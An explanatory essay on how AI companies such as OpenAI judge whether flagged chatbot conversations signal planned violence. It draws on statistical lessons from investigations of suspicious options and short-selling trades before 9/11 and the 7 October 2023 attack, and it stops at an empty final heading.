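# How AI companies can tell real warnings of planned harm from coincidence

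## The problem, and how a flagged chat reaches a decision

Companies that run AI chatbots search their users' conversations for signs that someone may be planning violence, and in rare cases they report a user to the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Identifying real threats is hard because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many of them write about violence at some point, and very few will hurt anyone. Another difficulty is that after an attack, people search the records and find old entries that now look like warnings.

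Financial investigators faced such traces long before chatbots existed. In the days before 11 September 2001, traders bought unusually large numbers of put options (contracts that gain value when a share price falls) on United Airlines and American Airlines, whose planes the attackers then hijacked. Many people later suspected that the attackers, or others close to them, had traded on advance knowledge of the attacks (Poteshman, 2006, *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American markets, opened a review on 12 September. It found no evidence that anyone had traded on advance knowledge, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a research group that obtained the Commission's report.

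In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account that broke the company's rules. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and decided not to tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nine people died, including the attacker, according to the news report *OpenAI says it will change ChatGPT safety protocols in the wake of mass shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025.

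Both cases raise the question of whether the trace was a sign of the event or only looks like one because the event happened. The airline trades turned out to have an ordinary explanation. The ChatGPT account did belong to a future killer, but how strong a warning it was in June 2025 also depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never harmed anyone, and O'Leary gave no figure for that.

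### The basic terms

A flag is a mark that an automatic system puts on a conversation, an account or a trade because it may matter. A false positive is a flag or police report about someone who was not planning harm. A miss is someone who was planning harm but was never flagged, or was flagged and then dismissed by a reviewer. Even afterwards, it is not always clear which label fits. For example, whether the Tumbler Ridge account was a miss in June 2025 depends partly on whether its owner already had a plan then, about eight months before the attack.

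The base rate is the share of the whole population that is planning the harm. For mass violence it is tiny, so even a good detector can flag far more harmless users than planners. If one user in a million were a planner (an invented figure), a system that wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand would still produce about a thousand false positives for each planner in the population.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share trades at $30 and an investor pays $1 for the right to sell it at $30 during the next month. If the price drops to $18, that right is worth $12. If the price rises, the investor loses only the $1. Short selling is another way to profit from a fall. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $30, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. The possible loss has no limit, because the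 price can keep rising. Neither practice is suspicious in itself. A fund that owns airline shares may buy puts as insurance, and according to Snopes, one US institution bought nearly all of the United Airlines puts of 6 September 2001 while also buying shares in American Airlines.

### Four things a trace can be

An odd trade or an alarming chat can come about in at least four ways. The examples here are invented.

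| Where the trace comes from | In a market | In a chat |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | An attacker buys puts on the airline he means to strike | A user works out when a building he means to attack is full |
| Knowledge of someone else's plan | The attacker's friend buys the same puts | A user asks what to do about a brother who talks of shooting his colleagues |
| An interest with no plan | An analyst thinks airlines are overpriced and bets on a fall | A novelist asks how past attackers got into buildings |
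| Chance | A fund adjusts its holdings in the wrong week | A visitor asks for a building's opening hours days before a stranger attacks it |

A user may know about an attack in advance because they are planning it or because they know of someone else's plan, and the two cases call for different responses. The user with the frightening brother is a witness, and banning the account may cut off someone trying to prevent an attack.

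Interest without a plan probably accounts for most of the violent material that reviewers read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists some examples: people ask about the news, try to understand an attack, express fear or anger, or write about violence as fiction, history or politics. This interest is hard to distinguish from a plan because a student and someone who wants to copy a past shooting can ask the same question about it, and a person who begins by studying the shooting can come to want to copy it. Coincidence also matters more as the records grow, because with enough stored conversations, some will happen to mention the town of an attack in the week it occurs.

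### The steps OpenAI described in April 2026

OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* on 28 April 2026, about two months after O'Leary's letter. It is the company's fullest public account of how a conversation gets from a first flag to a decision.

Software first analyses what users write and how they behave, and OpenAI names several of the tools. Classifiers sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem before they answer. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material, and blocklists hold items that the company has already ruled out. People can also start a case by reporting a concern. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a page last updated on 4 May 2026, lists reports from users and others outside the company alongside the company's own detection.

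A single message often doesn't show what someone intends. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can be worrying alongside something the same user wrote in another conversation. OpenAI therefore has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier exchanges that bear on a serious risk. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them when it replies. In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe-response performance across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others. That figure measures how well the chatbot responds, not how often the company finds someone who is really planning harm. OpenAI also describes the summaries as an aid to ChatGPT and doesn't mention human reviewers using them. The summaries scored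 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note would do more damage in a police report than in a chatbot's reply.

OpenAI had already said that its work against scams, cyberattacks and government influence campaigns focused on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. That approach may carry over only partly to violence, because a scam network repeats the same behavior across many accounts, while one angry person may leave only a handful of chats.

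A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because automatic systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance", as OpenAI puts it. The reviewer may find that the user broke the rules or might carry out an act of violence. If the case needs a more thorough look, the reviewer escalates it (passes it on). Otherwise the reviewer can dismiss it or move it down the queue as low risk.

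Moving a case down the queue is harmless only if somebody eventually reviews it. In an earlier description of the process, OpenAI mentioned "a small team" that could ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If that is right, a case placed low in the queue may never be reviewed, which has the same result as dismissing it.

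A limited number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation. Investigators assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company did not list the criteria. Futurism, in *Too Little, Too Late*, complained that OpenAI had not yet shared more detail about the system. The complaint is fair on this point, because an outsider cannot tell whether two investigators would reach the same answer about the same chat.

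The case then ends in a dismissal, a ban, a referral to the police, or both a ban and a referral. When OpenAI bans a user, it can also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It doesn't tell anyone else about most bans, even those for violence. In a referral, OpenAI reports someone to the police without being asked. It does this when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not specified a target, means and timing. Bans and referrals have different tests, so OpenAI can ban a user without referring them, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge account.

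Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI says it reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds. Neither its April post nor its moderation page describes a way to contest a referral to the police, and the person referred may not learn of it until the police arrive.

The number of cases that leave the process at each step is mostly unknown. On its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but in those cases the authorities approached the company. The page has no count of violence referrals. The figure of more than 200 for the third quarter came later, and Rijo points out that OpenAI gave it without the number of users or conversations, a comparison with earlier quarters or the number of arrests. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, but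 has not committed to particular statistics.

### What the reviewer can and cannot see

The reviewer works from text and account history, which can be extensive and may be more candid than anything the user tells a friend. But the reviewer usually can't see whether there is a gun in the house, whether the user has a police record, or whether a relative is already worried. Even the user's location can be uncertain. O'Leary promised to direct people to local helplines "when a user's location is known".

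An account's history can also miss some of a person's chats, because one person can have several accounts. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

Police officers and families can often fill these gaps. OpenAI acknowledged this in October 2026, writing in a passage Rijo quotes that they and others bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach". If an officer can check for weapons and earlier incidents within the hour, the company has a reason to refer cases to the police that it cannot resolve itself. But it would then be sending police to people it knows very little about, and for some of them the visit will be the most harmful result.

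The police may see less of a chat than the reviewer did. Rijo describes a farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing, over two months of chats, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what had prompted his remarks, which would make them harder to judge.

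### How far trades and chats are alike

The comparison with trading holds in three respects: attacks are rare, the records are so large that strange entries turn up all the time, and people often search them only once they know what happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission began its review the day after the attacks and worked backwards to 20 August. Similarly, after a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Mother Jones (2026) that it identified an account believed to be the suspect's after learning of the attack in late April 2025. Anyone who opens a known suspect's account will read every old question in the light of the crime, including questions that thousands of other people have asked.

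The comparison fails because a trade puts money at stake and a message to a chatbot does not. Someone who buys a put loses what they paid if the price does not fall, so a large purchase is at least evidence that the buyer had a serious reason, whether a belief about the price or a holding to protect. Investigators can also work out what the trade earned. Puts gain from a fall and call options (the right to buy at a fixed price) gain from a rise, so analysts commonly compare the volumes of the two to measure which way traders are betting, as Poteshman notes. People send chatbots jokes, stories, boasts and things they regret a minute later, and a reviewer cannot rank these messages by how much money was at stake.

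Chats do have two advantages as evidence. A company can read them before anything has happened, as OpenAI did in June 2025, and they may state the user's motive. A record of a trade shows a price, a quantity and a date, so the Commission had to look elsewhere to learn why anyone had bought those puts. A chatbot user may write down whom he hates and what he wants to do about it, though he may be making it up.

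## Checking whether a pattern is unusual at all

On 6 September 2001, investors traded about 25 put options on United Airlines for every call option. Four days later, the ratio for American Airlines was about six to one. Many people assume that the normal ratio is around one, and after the attacks they took both figures as evidence of foreknowledge without knowing how often ratios this high occur when no disaster follows. George Constantinides, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, said the trading was "so striking that it's hard to attribute it to chance". In a 2006 study, Poteshman set out to measure how often such ratios occur.

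He already had one reason to doubt the put-call ratio as a warning sign. On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines plane crashed in New York City. Three trading days earlier, on 7 November, the airline's put-call ratio had been 7.74, higher than the 6.09 of 10 September. Anyone who had trusted the ratio in September would have suspected terrorism again. But no option trader could have known about the crash in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) concluded that the first officer had moved the rudder pedals excessively and unnecessarily, and that the resulting forces broke off the tail fin.

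One false alarm does not establish how common such ratios are. For that, Poteshman needed years of ordinary trading.

### Three measures of the same trades

Poteshman used daily records from the Chicago Board Options Exchange. His history covers the 1,000 largest companies from 2 January 1990 to 4 September 2001, or almost 954,000 company-days. He left out market makers, the dealers who stand ready to trade with anyone. He compared this history with the four trading days before the attacks (5, 6, 7 and 10 September). Most commentators had focused on those days, and Osama bin Laden had said he learned the date of the attacks around the start of that period.

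The simplest of his three measures is close to the ratio that newspapers quote:

put-call measure = put trading ÷ call trading

"Trading" here means the net change in investors' positions, so his figures differ from the published ones. He gives 7.07 instead of 6.09 for American on 10 September, and 105.42 instead of 25.4 for United on 6 September.

This measure has a serious flaw, because it treats buying a put and selling one as the same thing. The seller of a put collects a fee and does best if the price does not fall, so the seller and the buyer are betting against each other. Poteshman therefore built a ratio that sorts positions by the direction in which they pay:

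short-long ratio = (positions that gain from a fall − positions that gain from a rise) ÷ all positions

The short-long ratio runs from −1, when every position is a bet on a rise, to +1, when every position is a bet on a fall. Suppose investors buy 400 puts, sell 400 puts, buy 100 calls and sell 100 calls. The put-call measure is 800 ÷ 200 = 4, which looks pessimistic. But 500 of the positions gain from a fall and 500 gain from a rise, so the short-long ratio is zero. On 5 September, United's put-call measure was 7.40, but its short-long ratio was −0.87, so most of that day's trading was a bet on a higher share price.

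His last measure ignores calls and looks only at how many puts investors bought:

abnormal put buying = (today's put buying − its usual level) ÷ its usual variation

The usual level is the daily average over a period of about six months that ends roughly a month before the day being checked. The usual variation is the standard deviation over the same period, which measures how much daily figures typically differ from their average.

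For each measure, Poteshman took the highest value for either airline during the four days and found its quantile, the share of historical values below it. A value at the 0.97 quantile is higher than about 97% of historical values.

| Measure | Highest value | Where it occurred | Quantile among single days | Quantile among four-day highs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put-call | 105.42 | United, 6 September | 0.97 | 0.89 |
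| Short-long | 0.89 | American, 10 September | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Abnormal put buying | 3.83 | American, 10 September | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The put-call measure becomes very large whenever call trading is close to zero, so United's 105.42 is less unusual than it seems beside the historical median of 0.32. The measure was infinite on at least one company-day in a hundred and exceeded 15.45 on one in twenty, so American's 7.07 the day before the attacks was outside the top 5%.

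### Why the highest of four days needs its own comparison

Commentators chose 6 and 10 September afterwards, by looking over several days and quoting the most extreme one. The highest of four daily values tends to be higher than the value from a single day, so Poteshman divided his historical data into about 238,000 windows of four trading days, took the highest value from each, and compared the September highs with those. The last column of the table shows the results.

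If the four days are independent, the chance of staying below the 0.80 quantile is 0.80 on any one day and 0.80⁴, or 0.41, on all four. The chance that at least one day reaches it is 1 − 0.80⁴ = 0.59, so most four-day windows should include a short-long ratio that only a fifth of single days would reach. The actual chance was about 0.51, probably because trading on neighbouring days tends to be alike. Poteshman writes that the activity "could hardly have been more ordinary" on this measure.

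Abnormal put buying was much stronger evidence that the trading was unusual. The chance that four independent days all stay below the 0.99 quantile is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, which matches the data. Only about 4% of ordinary four-day windows contained a day as extreme as 10 September was for American Airlines.

Poteshman gave this result more weight than the other two and concluded that the trading was consistent with investors having known of the attacks in advance. His main reason was that buying puts is the simplest way to profit from such knowledge, and this measure counts exactly those purchases. The ratios depend on call trading and put sales as well, which can hide a burst of put buying. He also argued that a burst just before major news could have another explanation only if some ordinary kind of trading happened to rise by an unusually large amount at the same time.

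He then checked whether market conditions could explain it, since investors may, for example, buy more puts after a share has fallen or when its trading is heavy. After allowing for recent returns and trading volumes, he estimated that the top 5% of values for American on 10 September began at 1.285 and the top 1% at 4.265. The actual value of 3.83 was in the top 5% but not the top 1%, so it was still unusual.

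But the buying was also consistent with any other reason to expect American's shares to fall, and Poteshman mentions that an analyst had recommended selling them the week before. He adds that the market makers did not raise their prices when the orders came in, which they would have done if they had suspected that the buyers knew something. Investigators later identified the main buyers and found ordinary reasons for their trades.

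The 0.96 also slightly overstates how unusual the pattern was. Poteshman took the higher of two airlines' values but compared it with windows for one company at a time, as he acknowledges in a footnote. If the airlines were independent, the chance that both would stay below that level is 0.96², or 0.92, so about 8% of ordinary windows would produce a value this high for at least one of them. The figure is also the most striking of three measures. Poteshman has a good reason for preferring it, but a reader cannot tell whether he chose it before seeing the numbers.

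### What later studies add

Poteshman also looked for bets against the whole market, using options on the S&P 500 share index, and found no clear evidence of unusual trading. Abnormal put buying reached the 0.82 quantile on the four-day comparison. But in *Was there Abnormal Trading in the S&P 500 Index Options*, Wong, Thompson and Teh (2011) tested several kinds of index puts and calls and rejected the hypothesis that trading before the attacks was normal. They also found patterns that fit three strategies for profiting from a fall.

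The two results can both be right, because whether trading looks unusual depends on which contracts and which test researchers use. Poteshman had warned that his index result could not rule out small or moderate bets, since investors traded more than 100 times as many index options as options on either airline. Even so, abnormal index trading is poor evidence that someone knew about a particular attack in advance, because investors who fear a recession also buy index puts.

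Chesney, Crameri and Mancini (2015), in *Detecting abnormal trading activities in option markets*, looked each day for the option contract whose open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) had grown most. They then counted how many of the previous 500 trading days had growth at least as large and reselling at least as low. They flagged the trade if no more than 5% of those days met both conditions and if trading in the shares showed no sign that the buyer was hedging.

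By this count, about six trades in two years matched the American Airlines trade of 10 September 2001. About fifteen, or roughly one every seven weeks, matched the United Airlines trade of 6 September, which produced the ratio of 25 to 1. Trades like these are uncommon, but they happen much more often than once a decade.

The method flagged 141 option trades on American Airlines between January 1996 and April 2006. To estimate how many trades it would flag by chance, Chesney and colleagues sorted all option trades on the airline into 1,000 groups by how unusual they were. They tested which groups earned money on average and subtracted the number expected to pass by chance. That left 98, which they treat as the number of truly abnormal trades, so some of the 141 were probably ordinary. An abnormal trade is not necessarily illegal, and they had no information about who the traders were.

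A stricter version of the test kept a flagged trade only if it later made an unusually large gain. Five American trades passed. Two came before a merger announcement in May 2000, two before 11 September, and one in August 2005, a few days before Hurricane Katrina. The 2005 trade may have been based on weather forecasts, but not on secret knowledge of the hurricane, which nobody had.

The stricter test is a poor way to detect foreknowledge because it selects trades by their outcome. American Airlines' shares fell by 39% when the market reopened on 17 September, so almost anyone who had bought puts shortly before made a lot of money, whatever they knew.

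Chesney and colleagues ran a kind of check that Poteshman's study lacks. They took five disasters that nobody could have planned, including an earthquake and a volcanic eruption, and searched for suspicious trades in the affected companies during the two weeks before each one. They found very few, and after correcting for luck they attributed all of them to chance. This result supports the correction, but it also confirms that a search before an unforeseeable event can turn up suspicious trades.

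Their choice of measure also mattered. A journalist reported in 2002 that put volume on both airlines had spiked repeatedly in the year before the attacks, which would make the September trading less remarkable. Chesney and colleagues reply that their method excludes most of those spikes because open interest did not rise much at the same time. Counting open interest instead of volume therefore leaves far fewer precedents in that year.

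### Searching many patterns and keeping the most striking

After 11 September, people could look for suspicious trading in American and United, other airlines, Boeing, insurers, or banks with offices at the World Trade Center. They could look at puts, calls or shares, over four days or three weeks. If someone makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a report mentions only the check that raised an alarm, the result will look like a one-in-twenty event.

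The size of the records makes this worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than 9.5 million transactions from the weeks before the attacks. Among that many, a one-in-a-million trade will turn up nine or ten times.

After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, social media users shared Google Trends charts that seemed to show people in Israel, Iran and the United States searching for one attacker's name beforehand. Silk (2025) explains in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* that Google Trends takes a sample of searches, gives the term's busiest moment a score of 100 and scales everything else to that, so the charts don't show the number of searches. When almost nobody searches for a name, a tiny fluctuation can score 100. Google told Silk that a spike in a rare term may not reflect any searches at all, because the company adds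 small random variations to protect privacy.

United's put-call measure of 105 had a similar weakness, because dividing almost any number by one close to zero gives a large result. Startup Daily's *How misinterpreting Google Trends data led to Bondi conspiracy theories* (2025), by a researcher who studies the tool, adds that other people share the attacker's name, including a footballer. It also describes a post about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk that put the odds of a search pattern at less than one in a billion, although thirty searches for one name and forty for another would have produced the same pattern.

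Two of the checks in these articles would work on any company's usage data. An analyst can look at the actual counts before an index or a percentage, and can draw a fresh sample, because a spike that disappears in the new sample was probably noise. The analyst should also check the time zone, since a wrong one can make searches from after an attack appear to come before it.

### A rise in questions about a concert hall

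In this invented example, an AI company uses software to track questions about 200 public buildings. About four users a day ask the company's chatbot when a certain concert hall is fullest or which entrances are open. One Thursday, eleven users ask.

The reviewer should first decide what to count, ideally before seeing the numbers. Counting users is better than counting messages, because a message count doesn't distinguish one person who asks eleven times from eleven people who each ask once. The topic should also stay fixed. If the reviewer starts with crowds and entrances, finds nothing, and then adds parking, seating plans and the names of the guards, each addition is another chance to find a rise. If use of the chatbot has doubled since last year, the reviewer should compare the share of all users who ask about the topic as well as the raw counts.

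For comparison, the company has records for the hall from 500 earlier days, 100 of which had an event.

| Comparison | Days with 11 or more users asking | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 10 of 500 | 2% |
| Days with an event | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Days without an event | 1 of 400 | 0.25% |

Eleven questions that Thursday would be ordinary if there was a concert, but much rarer than the overall figure suggests if the hall was closed. The rule for handling events has to be set before the reviewer sees the result. Otherwise, the reviewer could make the same eleven questions look ordinary or alarming by choosing which row to use.

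The time window matters just as it did for the airlines. If the reviewer found the Thursday by looking through a whole week, and each day has a 2% chance of such a rise, the chance of at least one that week is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%.

Then the reviewer has to count every search, including those the software ran and nobody looked at. Two hundred buildings over seven days make 1,400 building-days. If the other buildings are like the concert hall, a 2% event will occur about 28 times a week. Even the 0.25% event would occur three or four times a week if none of the buildings were hosting anything. These figures are for a single topic, so the number of chances triples if the software also tracks questions about guards and parking.

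A common correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the risk of any false alarm in the week at 5%, the company could flag only rises that occur on no more than one building-day in 28,000. The hall's 500 days of records are too few to show how large such a rise would be. Pooling all 200 buildings gives 100,000 building-days, which is barely enough and works only if the buildings are similar. This rule would also miss most real warnings.

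The company can instead accept some false leads if it knows roughly how many to expect. It may be able to review 28 small groups of conversations a week, but a rise in questions alone would not justify sending 28 reports to the police.

After an attack on the hall, the company can no longer choose its search rules without knowing where to look. But it can still run the same search on similar buildings and dates where nothing happened, much as Chesney and colleagues did with natural disasters. Ideally, the analyst reading the results would not know which building was attacked. If many of the other buildings produce a cluster just as striking, the cluster at the hall is weak evidence that anyone knew about the attack beforehand.

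These comparisons are only for patterns across many users. If someone writes that he will attack the hall on Saturday, the company doesn't need to check his message against last year's figures. A normal count doesn't rule out a threat, since a single planner may add just one question to the usual four. Even a very rare rise doesn't show how likely any of the eleven users is to be planning harm, because that also depends on how common such planning is among users in general. But a reviewer who reads their conversations may be able to explain the rise in a few minutes, for example if nine of them mention the same newly announced concert.

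## Tracing a suspicious pattern to the person behind it

Years before Poteshman published his study, US investigators had found the main buyers of the airline puts and asked why they had bought them, which nobody can learn from trading volumes alone.

Two appendices to the *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* and the one after it on securities trading, describe the investigators' work in detail. Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote the monograph as staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks. The commissioners did not approve the text, but the staff had read the investigators' unpublished reports, including notes of interviews with traders.

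### From 9.5 million trades to a few dozen interviews

On 17 September 2001, several agencies met at FBI headquarters and agreed that the SEC would lead the inquiry and involve the FBI as necessary. More than 40 SEC staff worked on the case at various times, and the stock exchanges ran their own searches.

The investigators first listed what someone with foreknowledge might have traded. They chose 103 airlines, insurers, financial firms, defence and security companies, travel firms, and companies with large operations near the World Trade Center, plus 32 funds that track a whole market or industry. They then searched more than 9.5 million transactions for anyone who had profited from the attacks by buying puts, selling short or buying defence shares, and for anyone who had sold a large holding just before the attacks.

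A search of recent purchases would miss anyone who bought early, so the SEC also obtained reports that named the holders of large option positions, whatever the purchase date. These reports helped to answer a rumour that somebody had made a fortune on puts and never collected it, because investigators would have found the position even if its owner had never cashed it in.

Greenburg (2003) recorded in *FBI Briefing on Trading*, a memo for the 9/11 Commission, that by 21 September 2001 the SEC had identified 29 accounts that had profited from the attacks, some through positions dating back to February 2000. It referred two of them to the FBI that day and more later. The SEC set a much lower bar for referral than usual, including any trade that had made a substantial profit from the attacks, even without a sign that the trader had known anything beforehand.

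Agents in New York then interviewed 25 to 30 traders, most at hedge funds and other institutions. They asked who the clients were and whether a client had suggested the trade, because an honest fund manager can place an order for someone who knows more than he does. A referral threshold that low produces mostly false positives, and none of these referrals led to a prosecution.

### The adviser and the newsletter

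A US investment adviser bought 95% of the United Airlines puts traded on 6 September. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, the firm managed $5.3 billion in hedge funds. Its chief executive and the trader who placed the order told the SEC that they had chosen the trade themselves. They expected airlines to do badly, partly because recent departure figures suggested that fewer people were flying and American Airlines had just disclosed weak results.

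Anyone could have made up that explanation after the attacks. But on 10 September the same adviser had bought 115,000 shares in American, on the theory that their price already reflected the bad news. A person who knew what would happen the next morning would hardly have bought them. The FBI investigated the adviser separately and also concluded that the trade had nothing to do with the attacks.

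The American puts of 10 September had a different origin. On Sunday 9 September, a newsletter sent by email and fax advised its subscribers to buy a particular put on American. The National Security Archive identifies it as *Options Hotline* and reports that it recommended the trade because the company was "under pressure". The SEC interviewed 28 people who bought that kind of put on the Monday, and 26 of them cited the newsletter. Another 27 buyers were on its subscriber list. The SEC also questioned the newsletter's author about how he had picked the trade, which the buyers' answers alone could not explain, and they could not show whether he had known about the attacks in advance.

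Poteshman's 4% figure for that Monday's put buying is based on ordinary trading, so it doesn't show how heavy put buying gets the morning after a newsletter recommends it. It would be astonishing for 53 strangers to pick the same contract on the same day without a common cause, but these people had all been sent the same advice. An even more improbable pattern would have strengthened the case against chance, but it would not have favoured a terrorist plot over a newsletter as the explanation.

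For two other trades, investigators found the explanation in the rest of the buyer's portfolio. On 7 September a New York hedge fund bought more than a third of the day's United puts and also held a bet against United through call options. But it owned 29,000 United shares too, and it lost $85,000 overall when trading resumed. A fund manager who had bought puts on the insurer AIG held 4.2 million AIG shares. He bought the puts as insurance because selling the shares would have brought a huge tax bill, and his fund lost money overall.

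An offshore account had made $5 million from a bet against a US share index shortly before the attacks. This time the owner's history was more useful. Investigators in a European country found that he was a very wealthy man who often made such bets and had lost $8 million on them in the previous six months.

A search for unusual transactions would have found the newsletter's readers long before it found the helper in Dubai who sent the hijackers money for the attacks, because his transfers looked ordinary. He wired them $119,500 in six transfers during 2000, including one of $70,000. He later said the amount hadn't worried him because he worked for a computer company, and computer companies in Dubai often moved such sums. None of the transfers raised significant suspicion. After the attacks, the FBI traced them through paperwork, including a copy of his work identity card that an exchange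 office had kept.

### How far to trust the inquiry

Outsiders cannot repeat the investigation, because they cannot look up the traders and check their stories. The SEC finished its internal report in May 2002 but released it only in 2010, after six years of requests. In its letter to the National Security Archive, the SEC (2010) said it had blacked out passages to protect personal privacy, internal deliberations and investigative techniques, which are normal legal grounds.

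Some of the underlying files are also gone. The Gipster's blog post *SEC* (2015) quotes the SEC's reply to a requester, which said that records behind a footnote in the 9/11 Commission's report "have been destroyed". This is a loss, though the Commission's staff had already examined the evidence, and a copy of the trades may survive elsewhere. A records request in MuckRock's *Trading Records Review* (2024) quotes another Commission memo, according to which the SEC gave the Justice Department a CD of all the relevant trades.

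A more serious objection is that investigators relied on what traders told them, and a guilty trader would also have given an innocent reason. The main explanations still hold because they rest on facts nobody could have arranged after the attacks: the purchase of American shares, a newsletter sent beforehand, its subscriber list, and a long-held stake in AIG.

The FBI checked other traders less thoroughly. Greenburg recorded that it never interviewed the people behind the first two accounts the SEC referred. One account had bought shares in a security company, and the other had sold 2,000 United shares short. Agents looked for ties to terrorism, found none and stopped. Finding no ties makes a terrorist link less likely, but it doesn't explain why someone made a trade. In Boston, an agent believed that colleagues had confirmed another buyer's story of a tip from his broker, but could not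 remember how.

Greenburg also noted that a market maker in Chicago, who had handled large orders for United puts, insisted the orders were suspicious whatever the regulators said. The market maker probably had not seen what else the buyers owned.

One case was still unresolved in 2003. On 10 September a professional short seller told his broker to sell $300,000 of shares in his children's accounts because he expected the market to collapse. A prosecutor later suggested in court that he might have known about the attacks, but prosecutors quickly dropped the allegation. The FBI found no link to terrorism, and one agent pointed out that the man was getting out of the market, not betting on a fall. The Commission staff's statement that every suspicious trade belonged to a legitimate strategy is therefore a little too strong. Their explanation of the airline puts is much better supported. The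 search could also have missed a small bet by someone with foreknowledge, since it concentrated on substantial profits.

### The short sales before 7 October 2023

Two months after Hamas attacked Israel, Jackson and Mitts (2023) argued in *Trading on Terror?* that informed traders had anticipated the attack and profited from it. Both are law professors, and Robert Jackson is a former SEC commissioner. Their most striking evidence came from a fund that holds Israeli shares and trades in New York.

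In September 2023, investors trading off the public exchanges sold short an average of 1,581 of the fund's shares a day, or 17% of the off-exchange volume, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?* (2023). On 2 October they sold 227,820 short, or 99%. Nearly all of the increase came from two trades 35 minutes apart, together worth about $12.3 million.

Jackson and Mitts compared that day with the previous 52 weeks, with September and October in each of the five years before, and with 3,570 trading days since 2009. It ranked 30th of the 3,570 days for the number of shares sold short and 15th for short sales as a share of trading volume. They said the volume was extremely unlikely to have occurred by chance. But it was unusual rather than extraordinary, since 30 days out of 3,570 is about two a year.

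They found an even larger spike on 3 April 2023. Israeli media later reported that Hamas had first planned its attack for 5 April and called it off when Israel raised its alert level. The authors thought the two spikes together made random noise less plausible.

They examined short positions in Bank Leumi, one of Israel's largest banks, on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange. These grew from 8.9 million shares on 14 September to nearly 13.4 million on 5 October. The first version of the paper put the profit on the added positions at 3.2 billion shekels, and Marginal Revolution's *Trading on terror* (2023) reproduced that figure from the abstract. The authors had read the exchange's prices as shekels, but it quotes them in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel. The correct profit was about 32 million shekels, or $8.6 million.

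They reissued the paper with a correction on 7 December, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*. A corrected text still puts the gain on all short positions in the bank at 98 billion shekels, more than twice the bank's market value, but multiplying 13.4 million shares by a fall of 7.34 shekels gives 98 million. The mistake made an ordinary-sized profit look enormous, but it did not affect the number of shares sold short.

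Yaniv Pagot, the exchange's head of trading, replied that short sellers in Tel Aviv cannot hide from the regulator. They must sign a lending agreement with a member of the exchange, he said in Globes' *Huge errors in US study about TASE short sellers*. According to Katanich's *Israel*, he also said that the Leumi position belonged to an Israeli bank that the exchange knew. This narrows down who was behind the position but does not quite settle it, because a bank can trade for a client. Pagot thought the bank's checks were too strict to let a terrorist organisation through, but he did not say who had wanted the position or why.

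The timing gives some support to a routine explanation. Globes examined exchange data showing that short positions in Leumi were 285 million shekels on 26 July, 407 million in the last week of September and 422 million on 5 October. So most of the rise came well before the attack.

The Israel Securities Authority, which regulates the market, searched for suspicious trading as soon as the war began and again after receiving the paper, and found nothing either time, according to Globes' *ISA*. It also said that average short positions in Tel Aviv had fallen before the attack, whereas Jackson and Mitts had charted a rise from August to 5 October. The regulator's reported statement included no dates or figures that would explain the difference.

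Mitts accepted the currency correction and stood by the rest. He told Axios (*Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims*) that the regulator had looked only at trading in Israel, so it had not addressed the New York fund or the options on Israeli companies that trade in the United States. Open interest in options that expired on 13 October, the first expiry date after the attack, had grown faster than in options that expired later. The authors found no such gap when they repeated the test for options that expired on 22 September, but they acknowledged that open interest does not show whether traders were betting on a rise or a fall.

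Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor, called the evidence of informed trading "strong" in a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) cites Mitts's later work on suspected informed trading in prediction markets.

### Testing the innocent explanations

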